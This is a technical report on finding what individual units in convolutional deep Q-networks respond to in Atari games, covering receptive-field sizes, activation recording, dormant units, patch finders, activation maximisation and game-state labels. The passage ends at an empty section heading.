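# Finding what single units respond to in convolutional Q-networks: the ball, the boundaries and the score

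## What a unit in a convolutional Q-network is and how much of the screen it sees

A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that learns to play a video game from pixels. It takes in the last few frames and estimates, for each possible action, the future reward if the player takes that action now. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues at DeepMind introduced the method in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), using seven Atari 2600 games, including Pong and Breakout. DeepMind published a larger version in *Nature* in 2015, which became the standard network for Atari research.

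Neither network received any description of a ball, a wall or a score, and neither had access to the emulator's memory, where the game stores these as numbers. But a network that reliably returns the ball in Pong must use the ball's position in some way, so researchers have looked for individual parts of the network that respond to one object. Judging whether they have found one requires knowing what counts as a part and how much of the screen feeds into it.

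### From pixels to action values

The training method is Q-learning. For a state $s$ and an action $a$, the value $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward the player can expect after taking $a$ in $s$ and playing as well as possible from then on, with later rewards counting for less. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, restate the 2015 set-up in detail: each step of delay multiplies a reward by $\gamma = 0.99$, so a point a hundred steps away is worth about 0.37 of a point now. During training the algorithm draws stored moves from a memory of past play and compares the network's estimate for each with a target,

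$$Y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'; \theta^-)$$

where $r$ is the reward that followed the move, $s'$ is the next state and $\theta^-$ is an older copy of the network's weights. It then adjusts the current weights to shrink the gap. In the Atari work $r$ is the change in the game's score, cut down to −1, 0 or 1. No term in this rule mentions a ball. If part of a trained network responds to the ball, the response may have helped to predict points, or the random starting weights may have contained it by accident.

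The Atari emulator produces colour frames 210 pixels high and 160 wide, 60 times a second. The 2015 pipeline converts them to greyscale, shrinks them to 84 by 84 and keeps every fourth one. The blog post *frame skipping and preprocessing for deep q networks on atari 2600 games* (2016) reconstructs two more details from an open-source reimplementation. The pipeline takes the brighter value at each pixel over two consecutive frames, because some games draw certain objects only on every other frame. It then combines the four most recent kept frames into one input, the frame stack, and successive stacks share three of their four frames. The oldest and newest frames in a stack are 12 emulator frames apart, a fifth of a second.

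A single frame shows where the ball is, and the stack also shows which way it is moving. The first few stacks of a game are an exception. *Paused Agent Replay Refresh* (2022), which reuses the 2015 pipeline, fills them with copies of the opening frame, so they contain little or no motion.

The input to the network is a block of 84 × 84 × 4 numbers. The first layer applies 32 filters to it. Each filter is a block of learned weights, 8 pixels by 8 and four frames deep. The network places the filter over one corner of the input, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it, adds up the products and a learned constant, and replaces the result with zero if it is negative. This number is an activation. The network then moves the filter by four pixels (its stride) and repeats the calculation with the same weights. The filter fits in (84 − 8)/4 + 1 = 20 positions along each side of the input,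 so it produces a 20 by 20 grid of activations.

The second layer applies 64 filters to those 32 grids, each 4 by 4 with a stride of two, which gives 64 grids of 9 by 9. The third applies 64 filters, each 3 by 3 with a stride of one, which gives 64 grids of 7 by 7. The network then puts these 3,136 numbers in a single list and passes them to a dense layer of 512 units, each of which has a separate weight for every number. The last layer combines the 512 activations into one Q-value for each action, and Atari games have up to 18 actions.

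In the rest of this report, a channel is one filter applied at every position of its input. A feature map is the grid of activations that a channel produces for one input. A unit is one cell of a feature map or one of the 512 values in the dense layer. Each third-layer channel has 49 units, which share one set of weights. The network has 160 channels in its three convolutional layers and 21,632 units, including those in the dense layer.

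Some researchers use "neuron" for a whole filter and its map, while others mean one position in the map (Feucht and Bau, *Neuron Interpretation*, 2024). *An Atari Model Zoo* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018) reports a "neuron" in the third layer that detects submarines in the game Seaquest, and marks the patch of screen that activated it in each frame. Marking the patch frame by frame makes sense only if the "neuron" is a whole channel, because a unit at one position draws on the same patch in every frame.

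### How large a patch each unit covers

A unit's receptive field is the patch of the screen that can affect its activation, so changes outside the patch leave the activation the same.

In the first layer, each unit's patch is the size of its filter, 8 pixels wide. Neighbouring patches start 4 pixels apart, so the unit in column $i$ (counting from zero) covers pixels $4i$ to $4i+7$.

A second-layer unit reads four neighbouring columns of first-layer units. If the first column covers pixels 0 to 7, the fourth covers pixels 12 to 19, so the second-layer unit covers a width of 20 pixels. The second layer's filters advance two first-layer columns at a time, or eight pixels, so unit $i$ covers pixels $8i$ to $8i+19$.

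A third-layer unit reads three neighbouring columns of second-layer units. For the first unit, these columns start at pixels 0, 8 and 16, and the last ends at 16 + 19 = 35, so the patch is 36 pixels wide. Because the third layer has a stride of one, neighbouring units remain eight pixels apart, and unit $i$ covers pixels $8i$ to $8i+35$. The last of the seven columns covers pixels 48 to 83, ending at the edge of the frame. The same holds for rows.

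*Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) gives the general formula for filters of width $k_l$ and stride $s_l$:

$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1) \prod_{m=1}^{l-1} s_m$$

For the third layer this comes to 1 + 7 + 3·4 + 2·(4·2) = 36, as it should.

| Layer | Filter, stride | Activations | Patch per unit | Pixels covered by column $i$ | Share of the screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
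| First convolution | 8 × 8, 4 | 20 × 20 × 32 | 8 × 8 | $4i$ to $4i+7$ | 0.9% |
| Second convolution | 4 × 4, 2 | 9 × 9 × 64 | 20 × 20 | $8i$ to $8i+19$ | 5.7% |
| Third convolution | 3 × 3, 1 | 7 × 7 × 64 | 36 × 36 | $8i$ to $8i+35$ | 18% |
| Dense | none | 512 | 84 × 84 | all | 100% |

The 2013 network was smaller, with 16 filters in its first convolutional layer, 32 in its second, and then 256 dense units. Because it had only two convolutional layers, no convolutional unit covered more than 20 by 20 pixels.

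These pixels belong to the shrunken frame, but positions read from the emulator's memory usually refer to the original one. The 2015 pipeline shrinks the original 160 columns and 210 rows to 84 each, so a third-layer patch that is square in the input covers about 69 columns and 90 rows of the original picture. Anyone who overlays activations on game footage has to scale the two directions separately.

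The patch is also an upper limit on the area that affects a unit. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) found that influence within a receptive field follows a bell curve, strongest at the centre, and that the effective area is only a fraction of the nominal one. One reason is that, in the Atari network for example, a pixel in the corner of a 36-pixel patch reaches the third-layer unit by a single route through the earlier layers, while a pixel near the centre reaches it by many.

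Some networks add a border of zeros around a layer's input so that the filters can hang over the edge, and this padding changes which pixels each unit covers. The sizes above assume no padding, which matches published descriptions. Dammann (2021), in *Deep Q-Learning and Explainable AI*, draws the 2015 network with maps of 20, 9 and 7 cells and 3,136 flattened values, and *Analytically Tractable Bayesian Deep Q-Learning* (2021) lists a padding of 0 for a network of the 2013 kind. But software under the same name can differ. RLHive's *Source code for hive.agents.qnets.atari.nature_atari_dqn* describes its model as the network from the Nature paper but pads the second and third layers by one cell. The second- and third-layer maps then grow to 10 by 10, and a third-layer unit covers pixels $8i-12$ to $8i+23$. An analyst who used the unpadded formula on that network would place every patch 12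 pixels too far right and down. It is safest to print the shape of each layer's output first.

### How little of that patch is ball

The objects of interest are tiny by comparison. In the emulator's frame, the Pong ball is about two pixels wide and four high, which one can check by counting pixels in a saved frame. The 2015 rescaling multiplies the width by 0.525 and the height by 0.4, which leaves the ball roughly 1 pixel wide and 1.6 high. The 2013 pipeline shrank the height less and left the ball about two pixels high. Since the ball rarely lines up with the new pixel grid, its brightness may spread over neighbouring pixels, and taking the maximum over two frames can lengthen it a little when it moves. Dammann, who tried to compress Atari frames with a second network, found that the Breakout ball was often noisy or poorly reconstructed because it too covers only a handful of pixels.

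The ball fills perhaps two of the 1,296 pixels in a third-layer patch. The rest may hold a paddle, a wall or digits, and a unit that fires when the ball is in its patch could be responding to one of those instead. Large patches are also more likely to overlap an object by chance, so any measure of how well a unit matches an object has to allow for this.

Each first-layer filter has a separate 8 by 8 slice of weights for each of the four stacked frames. Because a moving ball appears in a different place in each frame, a filter can come to prefer a direction of movement. Dammann shows one from a Breakout network whose heavy weights lie at the top right of the first slice and shift towards the bottom left over the following ones. It seems to respond to objects moving down and to the left. Such a filter can follow only slow movement, because a one-pixel ball that moves more than about two pixels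 between stacked frames leaves the filter's 8-pixel window before the fourth frame. Only deeper layers can put together the whole path of a faster ball.

Because the input stacks four frames, it contains four ball positions, and anyone comparing a unit's activity with "the position of the ball" has to pick one. The newest frame is the natural choice. Such and colleagues compared first-layer filters across games and found that, in networks trained by gradient methods such as Q-learning, the weights on older frames tend to be weaker.

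### Two senses of "tracking"

People say that a unit or a channel "tracks the ball", and they can mean two quite different things.

A third-layer channel that responds to the ball applies the same weights at every position, so if the ball moves eight pixels to the right against a plain background, the pattern in the feature map moves one cell to the right and otherwise stays the same. The height of the peak shows that a ball is present, and its position shows where. Smaller movements don't shift the pattern as exactly, because the ball then falls on different weights within each filter, and the peak can rise and fall as the ball travels even if the channel responds to nothing else. The active area may also be broad, because a ball in the very centre of the screen lies inside the receptive fields of 25 of the 49 units.

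A dense unit produces a single number for each input, rather than a map with a spot that can move. If the unit tracks the ball, this number changes with the ball's position. Suppose a ball channel is 1 in the column where the ball is and 0 elsewhere, and a dense unit has weights of 0 to 6 for the seven columns, from left to right. Its activation is then 0 when the ball is at the far left and rises to 6 as the ball crosses to the far right. If the weight were instead 1 for the middle column and 0 for the others, the unit would be active only when the ball was in the middle column. Both activations depend on the ball's position, but only the first would correlate linearly with its horizontal coordinate.

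An analyst who records only a convolutional channel's peak activation in each frame, and plots it over a game as an activation trace, loses the position of that peak. Even if the channel detected the ball perfectly, its trace could be nearly flat while the ball flies from side to side, and its correlation with the ball's coordinates could be close to zero. A single cell of the channel's map switches on and off as the ball enters and leaves the patch of the screen that the cell sees.

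### Where absolute position comes from

A channel applies the same weights to every patch of the screen, so it can follow the ball around, but the value of its activation does not indicate whether the ball is on the left or the right. If a patch near the left of the screen and a patch near the right contain the same pixels, the two activations are identical. The input does not include pixel coordinates, and without padding nothing else distinguishes the two places.

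A channel can respond to "ball near the left wall" if its patch also includes a visible landmark, such as the edge of the playing field, a row of bricks or a paddle that always stays on one side, because the weights can combine the landmark with the ball. First-layer patches are mostly too small for this. Third-layer patches span over 40% of the screen in each direction, and many of them will include something fixed. In a padded network, the zeros beyond the border provide a landmark even when the screen is blank. In the RLHive version, 64 of the 100 positions in a third-layer map draw on padding, either directly or through the previous layer, so a channel that seems to respond to a boundary may be partly responding to these zeros.

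The dense layer is the first layer where a single unit's activation can represent the absolute position of a ball in open space. Each dense unit has its own weight for every cell of every third-layer map, so a spot on the left and a spot on the right can affect it in opposite directions. The layer sizes give a total of about 1.7 million weights (van Hasselt and colleagues put the total at roughly 1.5 million), and 1.6 million of them connect the third layer to the dense one. These separate weights also make dense units harder to interpret. A dense unit can respond to several objects, and a network may spread more features over its units than it has units, which is called superposition.

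### Whether the score is in the picture

The score enters the set-up in two ways, which a search for a "score unit" has to distinguish. The emulator passes the change in score to the learning algorithm as a numerical reward, which the algorithm uses to compute the training target but the network never receives as input. Most of these games also print the score on the screen, and the network can respond to the digits only if they remain in the image after preprocessing.

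The score digits probably did not reach the 2013 network, at least in games that print them at the top of the screen. Mnih and colleagues shrank each frame to 110 rows by 84 columns and then cut out an 84 by 84 region that "roughly captures the playing area". They did this because their graphics-card code for convolutions required square inputs, not to hide the score. The crop removed 26 of the 110 rows, or about 50 rows of the original picture. They do not say which rows they removed, so one would have to look at the cropped frames from a particular game to be certain that no digits remain.

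The 2015 version kept the whole frame. Van Hasselt and colleagues, who say their network is exactly the 2015 one, describe its input as the last four frames, rescaled and in greyscale, and mention no cropping. Such and colleagues describe the standard input as the full 210 by 160 image reduced to 84 by 84. The 2016 blog post reached the same conclusion from the reimplementation's code, and its author found it odd to leave the score in.

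In a network of the 2015 type, a unit could in principle respond to the printed score. Digits within the top 16 rows of the shrunken frame can affect only the top two rows of a third-layer map, at most 14 of its 49 units, so a convolutional response to them should appear only there. With the 2013 cropping, a unit whose activation rises with the score must usually be responding to something other than the digits that changes as points accumulate. In Breakout, the obvious candidate is the growing gap in the wall of bricks, which is just as visible to the 2015 network.

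## Recording activations over a game and finding what excites a unit

A unit's receptive field determines which part of the screen can affect it, but not which object in that part does. To identify the object, an analyst runs the network on the game, saves its activations along with the frames, and looks for what the frames with strong activations have in common. Choices made before recording, such as how randomly the network plays, limit what the analyst can find.

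### Choosing a checkpoint and recording the game

A checkpoint is a copy of the network's weights from one moment in training. Analysts usually use the final one, but they also need an untrained copy for comparison, because a channel with random weights may respond to objects too. The Atari Zoo, the collection of networks that Such and colleagues released with their paper, has both for most of its algorithms. It covers 55 games with at least three training runs each. It also keeps copies from during each run, saved after one, two, four, six and ten hours, after 400 million and one billion game frames, and when the network reached human-level scores, if it did.

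Its networks for DQN and Rainbow, a stronger descendant of DQN, are exceptions because they come from Dopamine, a Google research library that released only final weights. Anyone who analyses them has to make the untrained copy by drawing new random weights. It is also worth recording more than one training run. Channel 17 in one run doesn't correspond to channel 17 in another, so the analyst has to search each run afresh.

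The network then plays the game. Because the emulator is deterministic, a network that always takes the action with the highest Q-value can repeat itself. Seng, Zhang and Shi (2021), in *Visual Analysis of Deep Q-network*, compared two stretches of Pong almost 4,000 steps apart and found that the ball followed nearly the same path in both, although the agent's actions differed. Their Breakout agent went through the same loop of movements four times before a random action broke it. A recording of such play may contain thousands of frames but only a few dozen distinct ball positions.

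The standard remedy is to take a random action with a small probability $\epsilon$ at each step. In *DQNViz*, Wang, Gou and colleagues compared two values of $\epsilon$ over 25,000 steps of Breakout, averaging ten runs. At 2% the agent collected about 3,800 points over 9.9 games, and at 5% it collected about 4,200 over 16.6 games. Random actions sometimes made it lose a life, but they also got it out of repeating patterns.

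For more varied frames, $\epsilon$ can go higher still. Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019) gathered 10,000 frames with $\epsilon = 0.1$ in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Settings meant for measuring scores are a poor choice here. For example, Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) used an evaluation value of 0.001 in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which gives one random action in about 67 seconds of play. But too much randomness fills the recording with situations the trained agent rarely reaches. Playing some episodes at a low $\epsilon$ and some at a high one captures both typical and unusual situations.

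Such and colleagues saved 2,500 steps for each network. At 15 decisions a second, that is under three minutes of play, which is plenty for an object that is always on the screen but gives little data on anything that happens once a game. Longer recordings need little storage. All 21,632 activations take about 87 kilobytes per step as four-byte numbers, so 10,000 steps fit in less than a gigabyte.

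For each step, the Atari Zoo stores the original colour frame, the four-frame stack that the network received, the emulator's memory and the hidden activations. Game-state labels such as the ball's position come from the memory, which is only 1,024 bits long. It makes sense to also record the chosen action and whether it was random. It is most important to pair each step's activations with the stack that produced them, rather than with the frame returned after the action, which shows the ball four emulator frames later. It is also useful to save a unit's value before the network replaces negative numbers with zero, because this shows how close an inactive unit was to firing.

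### Setting aside units that almost never fire

Some units in a trained network are zero on almost every frame. The analyst can't learn anything from them, and rescaling each map to full brightness in a picture can make their faint noise look like a response.

Sokar and colleagues call such units dormant and score them as follows. If $h_i(x)$ is the activation of unit $i$ on input $x$, and the layer has $H$ units, then

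$$s_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\,|h_i(x)|}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_x\,|h_k(x)|}$$

where $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over a sample of inputs. The score is the unit's average activation divided by the average for its layer, and a unit is dormant if the score is no higher than a threshold $\tau$. In a layer whose units average 0.4, a unit that averages 0.008 scores 0.02. It counts as dormant at $\tau = 0.025$ but not at $\tau = 0$, which only catches units that never fire at all. (The paper describes the scores as adding up to 1 within a layer, but by its own formula they average 1. The difference matters to anyone writing the code, because under the first reading a threshold of 0.025 would be nearly 13 times the average score in the 512-unit dense layer.) For a convolutional channel, one can average over the positions in its map as well as over the frames.

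Sokar and colleagues found that the share of dormant units rises steadily while a DQN trains. They attributed this mainly to the training target, which keeps changing because it depends on the network's own estimates. When they trained an image classifier on fixed labels, the share fell, but when they reshuffled the labels every 20 epochs, it jumped at each reshuffle. Dormant units tended to stay dormant, and removing them during training didn't change the agent's scores. The removal result supports leaving dormant units out of an analysis, but it comes from experiments at $\tau = 0$, so it doesn't cover units that fire a little.

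The number of units this removes depends on the network. *Hadamard Representation* (2024) reports that around 60% of units become dormant during training if they set negative values to zero, as DQN's do, and about 40% if they use the S-shaped tanh function. Sokar and colleagues found more dormant units when the algorithm made more weight updates per step of play, so it is better to count them than to assume either figure.

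A unit that detects a rare object can look dormant if the threshold is too high. Suppose a unit has an activation of 20 on one frame in a thousand and zero on the rest. Its average is 0.02, and in the layer above it scores 0.05. A threshold of 0.025 would keep the unit, but 0.1 would discard it. Sokar and colleagues preferred 0.1 for most of their experiments, but they were resetting weak units during training, and the value that helps an agent learn may not suit finding what units respond to.

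For the same reason, the full recording is safer to use than a small sample. Sokar and colleagues found about the same percentage of dormant units with 32 frames as with 1,024. But a sample of 64 independent frames has only a 6% chance of including one on which that rare unit fires, so a stable percentage doesn't guarantee that any particular unit is classified correctly.

Another way to define dormancy, used in *Simplicial Embeddings Improve Sample Efficiency in Actor-Critic Agents* (2025), is to count activations smaller than a fixed number such as 0.00001. This is easier to compute but ignores the scale of the layer. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a tanh unit stuck at a high value isn't dormant by the activation score. Such a unit is no more informative than a silent one, so it also helps to check how much each activation varies over the recording.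 *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning* (2025) argues that activation scores miss whether a unit can still learn, which is a serious problem for training but much less of one when analyzing frozen weights.

### Movies, traces and first-layer weights

The quickest way to get an impression of the remaining units is to watch an activation movie, which plays the game next to the network's activations. The Atari Zoo's version shows the colour frame on the left and, on the right from top to bottom, the processed input, the maps of the three convolutional layers, the dense layer and the Q-values. The viewer looks for a bright spot that moves when an object moves. This is how Such and colleagues first noticed their submarine channel, in a network trained with Ape-X, another descendant of DQN.

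A movie of the activations is useful for suggesting candidates but bad for confirming them, because nobody can watch 160 maps at once and viewers notice whatever is bright and moving. The brightness scale also affects what stands out. With one scale for the whole layer, weak channels disappear, and with a separate scale for each channel, weak and strong ones look alike.

An activation trace plots a unit's activity over a whole game, with time on the horizontal axis. It shows the activation itself for a dense unit and the peak value of the map for a channel. Channels get two more lines for the peak's row and column, since the peak's height doesn't show its position. The shape of the trace is a hint about what the unit responds to. A unit that follows the score should climb in steps and drop back when a new game starts, while one that follows the ball's horizontal position should swing back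 and forth.

Pauses in the game are especially useful for checking whether a channel responds to the ball. In the Pong recording by Seng and colleagues, the first point ran from step 0 to step 91 and the second from step 92 to step 186, and the ball was off the screen for a while after each point. A ball channel's trace should fall during those gaps. If a channel's trace stays high, the channel is probably responding to a paddle or the background.

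Only the first layer's weights apply directly to pixels, so a picture of a first-layer filter is also a picture of the input that excites it most. Uber's *Creating a Zoo of Atari-Playing Agents* (2019), a walk-through of the Atari Zoo, shows each filter as a row of four 8 by 8 squares, from the oldest frame on the left to the current one on the right. The direction of motion a filter responds to, if any, can be seen in how its largest positive weights shift from one square to the next.

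Suppose a filter's heavy weights lie in column 6 of the square of weights for the oldest frame, and in columns 5, 4 and 3 of the squares for the following frames. A bright dot that moves one pixel to the left between stacked frames then lands on heavy weights all four times, while a dot moving to the right lands on them at most once. One pixel of the shrunken image is 1.9 columns of the original picture, and stacked frames are four emulator frames apart, so this filter responds most strongly to a leftward speed of about half a column per emulator frame. If the heavy weights instead stay in one place but change sign from one square to the next, the filter responds to something that blinks.

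Many filters are harder to read than this. The weights on older frames are faint, to a degree that varies from game to game, so a shift is difficult to see. Such and colleagues found edge-like patterns in some filters, but never as crisp as those in networks trained on photographs. In the game Venture, which DQN often failed to learn, its filters looked more like random ones. A network that plays badly is therefore a poor place to look for direction filters, and comparing its weights with the untrained ones shows whether there is any structure to explain.

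### The patch finder

A movie or trace produces a candidate channel, and the next step is to see what its strongest responses have in common. Such and colleagues automated this with a tool that finds the image patches that excite a channel most. It works as follows:

1. Run every recorded frame stack through the network and store the chosen channel's map.
2. Find the largest activation in each map and note its row and column.
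3. Sort the frames by that largest activation, from highest to lowest.
4. For the frames at the top of the list, convert the row and column into a patch of the screen, using the layer's receptive field.
5. Draw a square round the patch, or cut it out and display it.

In the unpadded network, a third-layer unit at position $i$ covers pixels $8i$ to $8i+35$ along each axis. If a channel's 7 by 7 map peaks at row 2, column 5, counting from zero, the unit there covers rows 16 to 51 and columns 40 to 75 of the shrunken image. The centre of this patch, where influence is usually strongest, is near row 34, column 58. Multiplying vertical positions by 210/84 and horizontal ones by 160/84 converts the patch to the original footage, where it covers roughly rows 40 to 129 and columns 76 to 144.

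The patch should come from all four frames of the stack, since the channel may be responding to movement or to something visible only in an older frame. Neighbouring steps have almost the same input, so the top six patches may all show the same event. A simple way to limit this is to skip any frame within, say, 50 steps of one already on the list.

The top six patches Uber displayed for the submarine channel all contained the submarine. More surprisingly, one first-layer filter in a Rainbow network always peaked at the same place on the screen, which suggests that it responds to a fixed landmark rather than a moving object. The locations from step 2 are therefore worth plotting before looking at any patches.

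The tool works only partly for the dense layer, whose units have no maps. It has to show the whole frames that activate these units most strongly, and the analyst has to work out which object on the screen matters.

### Why the top of the list is not enough

Six frames out of 10,000, the top 0.06%, show what a channel responds to most, but it can also respond to other things slightly less. Suppose the submarine produces peaks between 8 and 10 and an enemy fish produces peaks between 4 and 6. The top of the list then contains only submarines, and the fish appear only among the mid-range activations. The channel looks like a pure submarine detector, even though it fires for fish throughout the game.

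Frames with low activations reveal the opposite error. If the ball is plainly visible in one of them, the channel isn't a general ball detector, however convincing its top patches are. It may respond only when the ball is moving downwards or is close to a paddle. A low value can also be correct because the object is hidden. *Understanding RL Vision*, which traces a game-playing network's failures, describes an agent that hit a buzzsaw because an enemy had briefly hidden it. A buzzsaw channel ought to be inactive in such a frame.

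To cover the range of activations, the analyst can sort the frames by peak activation, divide them into about ten groups and view a few random frames from each. Frames with a peak of exactly zero form a separate group. They have no location to project, so the analyst has to look at the whole screen. It also helps to select some frames by content instead of activation, for example 50 frames with the ball in flight, and see how the channel responds to them. With labels from the emulator's memory, the analyst can measure how closely the channel's response matches that content.

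### What two visual analytics systems show

Two published tools put the recording and viewing into a single interface, and both include some information about the convolutional layers.

Seng and colleagues' system takes one frame, finds the most active unit in the whole third layer, and draws a box round that unit's receptive field, whereas the patch finder starts with a channel and finds the frames that excite it most. In their Pong examples, the box contained the ball during normal play and the opponent's paddle when the ball was off the screen. In a frame where the agent was missing the ball, the box did not contain the ball. In Breakout, the box contained the ball whenever there was one.

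This is weaker evidence for a ball unit than it sounds. The most active unit can belong to a different channel in each frame, so the boxes don't show that any one channel follows the ball. The boxes are also so large that one placed at random would contain a ball at the centre of the screen about half the time. Finally, Seng and colleagues selected the examples and gave no count over all frames.

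Their second image comes from guided backpropagation, which works backwards from an output to the pixels and passes the signal through a unit only if the unit was active and the signal is positive. It highlights roughly those pixels that would raise the output if they became brighter. The ball stood out most in both Pong and Breakout, followed by the opponent's paddle in Pong and the player's paddle in Breakout. The image relates to the network's decision, so it doesn't identify the unit responsible.

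Wang and colleagues built DQNViz mainly to study behaviour, and its largest view summarises 25,000 steps of actions and rewards. It also applies guided backpropagation to the convolutional part of the network and shows images from epochs 0, 10 and 120 of training side by side. The comparison with epoch 0 is valuable because earlier research, as Rupprecht and colleagues note, found that such methods can produce believable pictures even from networks with random weights. Saldanha (2019), in *ReLVis*, criticised DQNViz for being specialised to a single game with few actions. The system in *Visual Analytics for RNN-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to studying single units, since it ranks the individual memory cells of a recurrent network by several measures and lets the user perturb them.

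### Activation maximisation

All of these methods depend on what happened to occur in the recorded games. Activation maximisation drops the recording and constructs an input that excites the unit as strongly as possible. The weights stay fixed and the pixels change. If $a(x)$ is the unit's activation on input $x$, the aim is to find

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \big[a(x) - \lambda R(x)\big]$$

where $R(x)$ is a penalty for unnatural images and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The search starts from random noise and repeats the update

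$$x \leftarrow x + \eta \, \nabla_x \big[a(x) - \lambda R(x)\big]$$

For each pixel in the four frames, the gradient $\nabla_x$ gives how much the bracketed expression would change if that pixel became slightly brighter, and $\eta$ is the step size. A unit whose output is zero on the starting noise has no gradient to follow, so it is better to maximise its value before the ReLU sets negative values to zero.

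One can optimise an image to maximise either a single cell of a channel's map or the whole map. Maximising the whole map tends to produce the same pattern everywhere, because a copy at each location raises the activation of the cell there. Uber's image for the submarine channel is a tiling of submarine-like blobs, and when Uber fed it back into the network, the channel was highly active across its entire map. The image suggests what shape the channel responds to, but not how many such objects normally activate it or where.

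Such and colleagues ran the method on DQN and Rainbow networks with Lucid, an image-synthesis library. For most images they added only jitter, which shifts the input by a few random pixels between updates so that the result doesn't depend on exact alignment. For some they also penalised differences between neighbouring pixels, to smooth the image, and total brightness, to darken pixels that contribute nothing.

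Only some of the images seemed interpretable. In the first layer, both networks gave edge-like patterns in Seaquest. In the third layer, the Seaquest images seemed to contain particular objects and blinking, and the Pong images contained vertical lines and small shapes resembling balls. For the dense layer, Such and colleagues made images for the first three units of each network on Freeway, a game about crossing a road. One of the three Rainbow images appeared to show the lanes. At the output, a Rainbow image for Seaquest appeared to include the submarine's position and the seabed. Neither maximising nor minimising DQN's Q-values for the same game produced anything interpretable.

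The difference at the output may come from what the outputs represent. Rainbow predicts a probability for each possible return, and its image maximised the probability of a low return, which corresponds to a fairly specific kind of situation. A Q-value is a weighted sum of 512 dense activations, so any pattern that raises enough of them can increase it. This explanation is untested, and the comparison covers only one output from each network in one game.

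Even the better images need checking against real frames. The first image for Rainbow's third layer in Seaquest contained objects that blink, and the patch finder supported this by showing that the channel responds most when the submarine blinks before running out of oxygen. The image for the third channel was unclear, but that channel's top patches showed the submarine close to the surface. Such and colleagues also tuned the penalties for the third-layer Seaquest images by hand to improve their quality, so the analyst's expectations could have influenced the result.

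### Keeping the images close to the game

Rupprecht and colleagues had less success with the plain method. They tried several smoothness penalties, blurring, jitter, rotation and scaling on a DQN, but the images always ended up far from anything the game could display. They concluded that the features in such networks are not complex enough to reconstruct a meaningful frame. This is partly consistent with the findings of Such and colleagues, who also failed with DQN's outputs and got their interpretable-looking images from Rainbow or from convolutional layers.

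Their solution was to search only among images that resemble the game. They trained a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses each frame into a distribution over 100 numbers and a decoder turns such numbers back into a frame. The search then changes the 100 numbers, not the pixels:

$$E(x) = T\big(\pi(g(x,z))\big) + \alpha R(x)$$

Here $x$ is the mean and spread of the compressed description, $z$ is random noise, $g$ is the decoder, $\pi$ is the agent's output and $T$ is the target, with its sign set so that lower is better. The term $R$ keeps $x$ close to the distribution the decoder learned from. Gradient descent on $E$ gives a game-like frame that meets the target.

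An ordinary autoencoder loses the ball, because one or two wrong pixels hardly add to the total error. Rupprecht and colleagues therefore weighted the error by guided backpropagation, so that pixels important to the agent counted for more, and added a penalty whenever the agent's output on the reconstruction differed from its output on the real frame. To test the result, they let the agent play while it received only reconstructed frames, and averaged its score over 20 runs:

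| What the agent received | Pong | Atlantis | Q*bert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real frames | 14 | 108 | 64 |
| Frames from an ordinary autoencoder | −8 | 95 | 26 |
| Frames from the weighted error alone | 4 | 98 | 28 |
| Frames from the full method | 14 | 109 | 31 |

The full method preserved everything the agent needed in Pong, but in Q*bert the agent lost about half its score. The synthetic Q*bert frames must therefore be missing something that matters to the agent, so an object's absence from one of them is only weak evidence that the agent doesn't need it.

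The targets in these experiments were Q-values, but $T$ can be any function the user chooses, including the activation of a single unit. The decoder makes realistic images, but it also reproduces patterns from the recorded games. If the paddle is nearly always below the ball in the training frames, it will tend to be below the ball in the synthetic ones, and a unit that responds only to the paddle will still yield an image with both the paddle and the ball.

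The method exposed a fault in one agent. In Seaquest the submarine has to surface for air, so moving up should be the most valuable action when oxygen is low. Rupprecht and colleagues generated frames with a high Q-value for each action in turn, and many of the frames showed low oxygen regardless of the action. They suspected that the agent had not learned to surface, and when they watched it play, it died mainly from suffocation.

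## Measuring whether a unit matches an object

To measure how well a channel matches the ball, an analyst needs the ball's true position in every frame, a score that compares that position with the channel's activations, and an estimate of the score a channel would get by chance. The estimate is the hardest to get right, because an Atari screen holds few objects and they tend to move together.

### Where the labels come from

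A game-state label is the true position or value of an object, usually read from the emulator's 128 bytes of memory. It is hard to know which byte stores which position or value.

*Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (Anand, Racah and colleagues, 2019) presents the Atari Annotated RAM Interface (AtariARI), which uses annotated copies of the games' machine code to label variables in memory. It covers 308 variables in 22 games and returns the labels with each frame. Pong has six: the ball's two coordinates, the height of each paddle and the two scores. Breakout has 35, including 31 miscellaneous variables, some of which record whether bricks are present. Each variable is a single byte, so it can't hold a number above 255, but the trained agent that Anand and colleagues recorded averaged 580 points in Breakout. It is safer to calculate the score by adding up the emulator's rewards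 before the pipeline clips them.

In *OCAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2023) found which bytes of memory store object positions. While humans, random agents or DQN agents played, a vision program tracked each object by its colour and expected position, and a script correlated the tracked positions with all 128 bytes. They could also change one byte at a time and watch what moved on the screen. Their tool lists every object's category, position, size and colour. It can get these from memory in 44 games or from the picture in 46, and using memory is about 50 times faster.

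Games often add a fixed offset to an object's position when they draw it. AtariARI's raw bytes leave this offset out, but OCAtari applies it. Leaving it out doesn't affect a correlation, but the offset would show up as error in a score based on distance in pixels.

OCAtari's two versions also differ on hidden objects. The memory version keeps listing an object that blinks or passes behind another, while the vision version lists only what is in the picture. The network receives only the picture, so the vision labels are better for testing whether a unit detects that an object is present. Delfosse and colleagues compared the two versions on seven games, counting a match when the centres lay within five pixels in the original picture, which is only two or three pixels in the shrunken frame. The F1 score, which penalises both missed and spurious objects, was about 94%.

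Neither tool labels boundaries. OCAtari treats Pong's walls as background, so the analyst has to draw a mask over them by hand. One mask per game is enough because the walls never move.

### What a random network already contains

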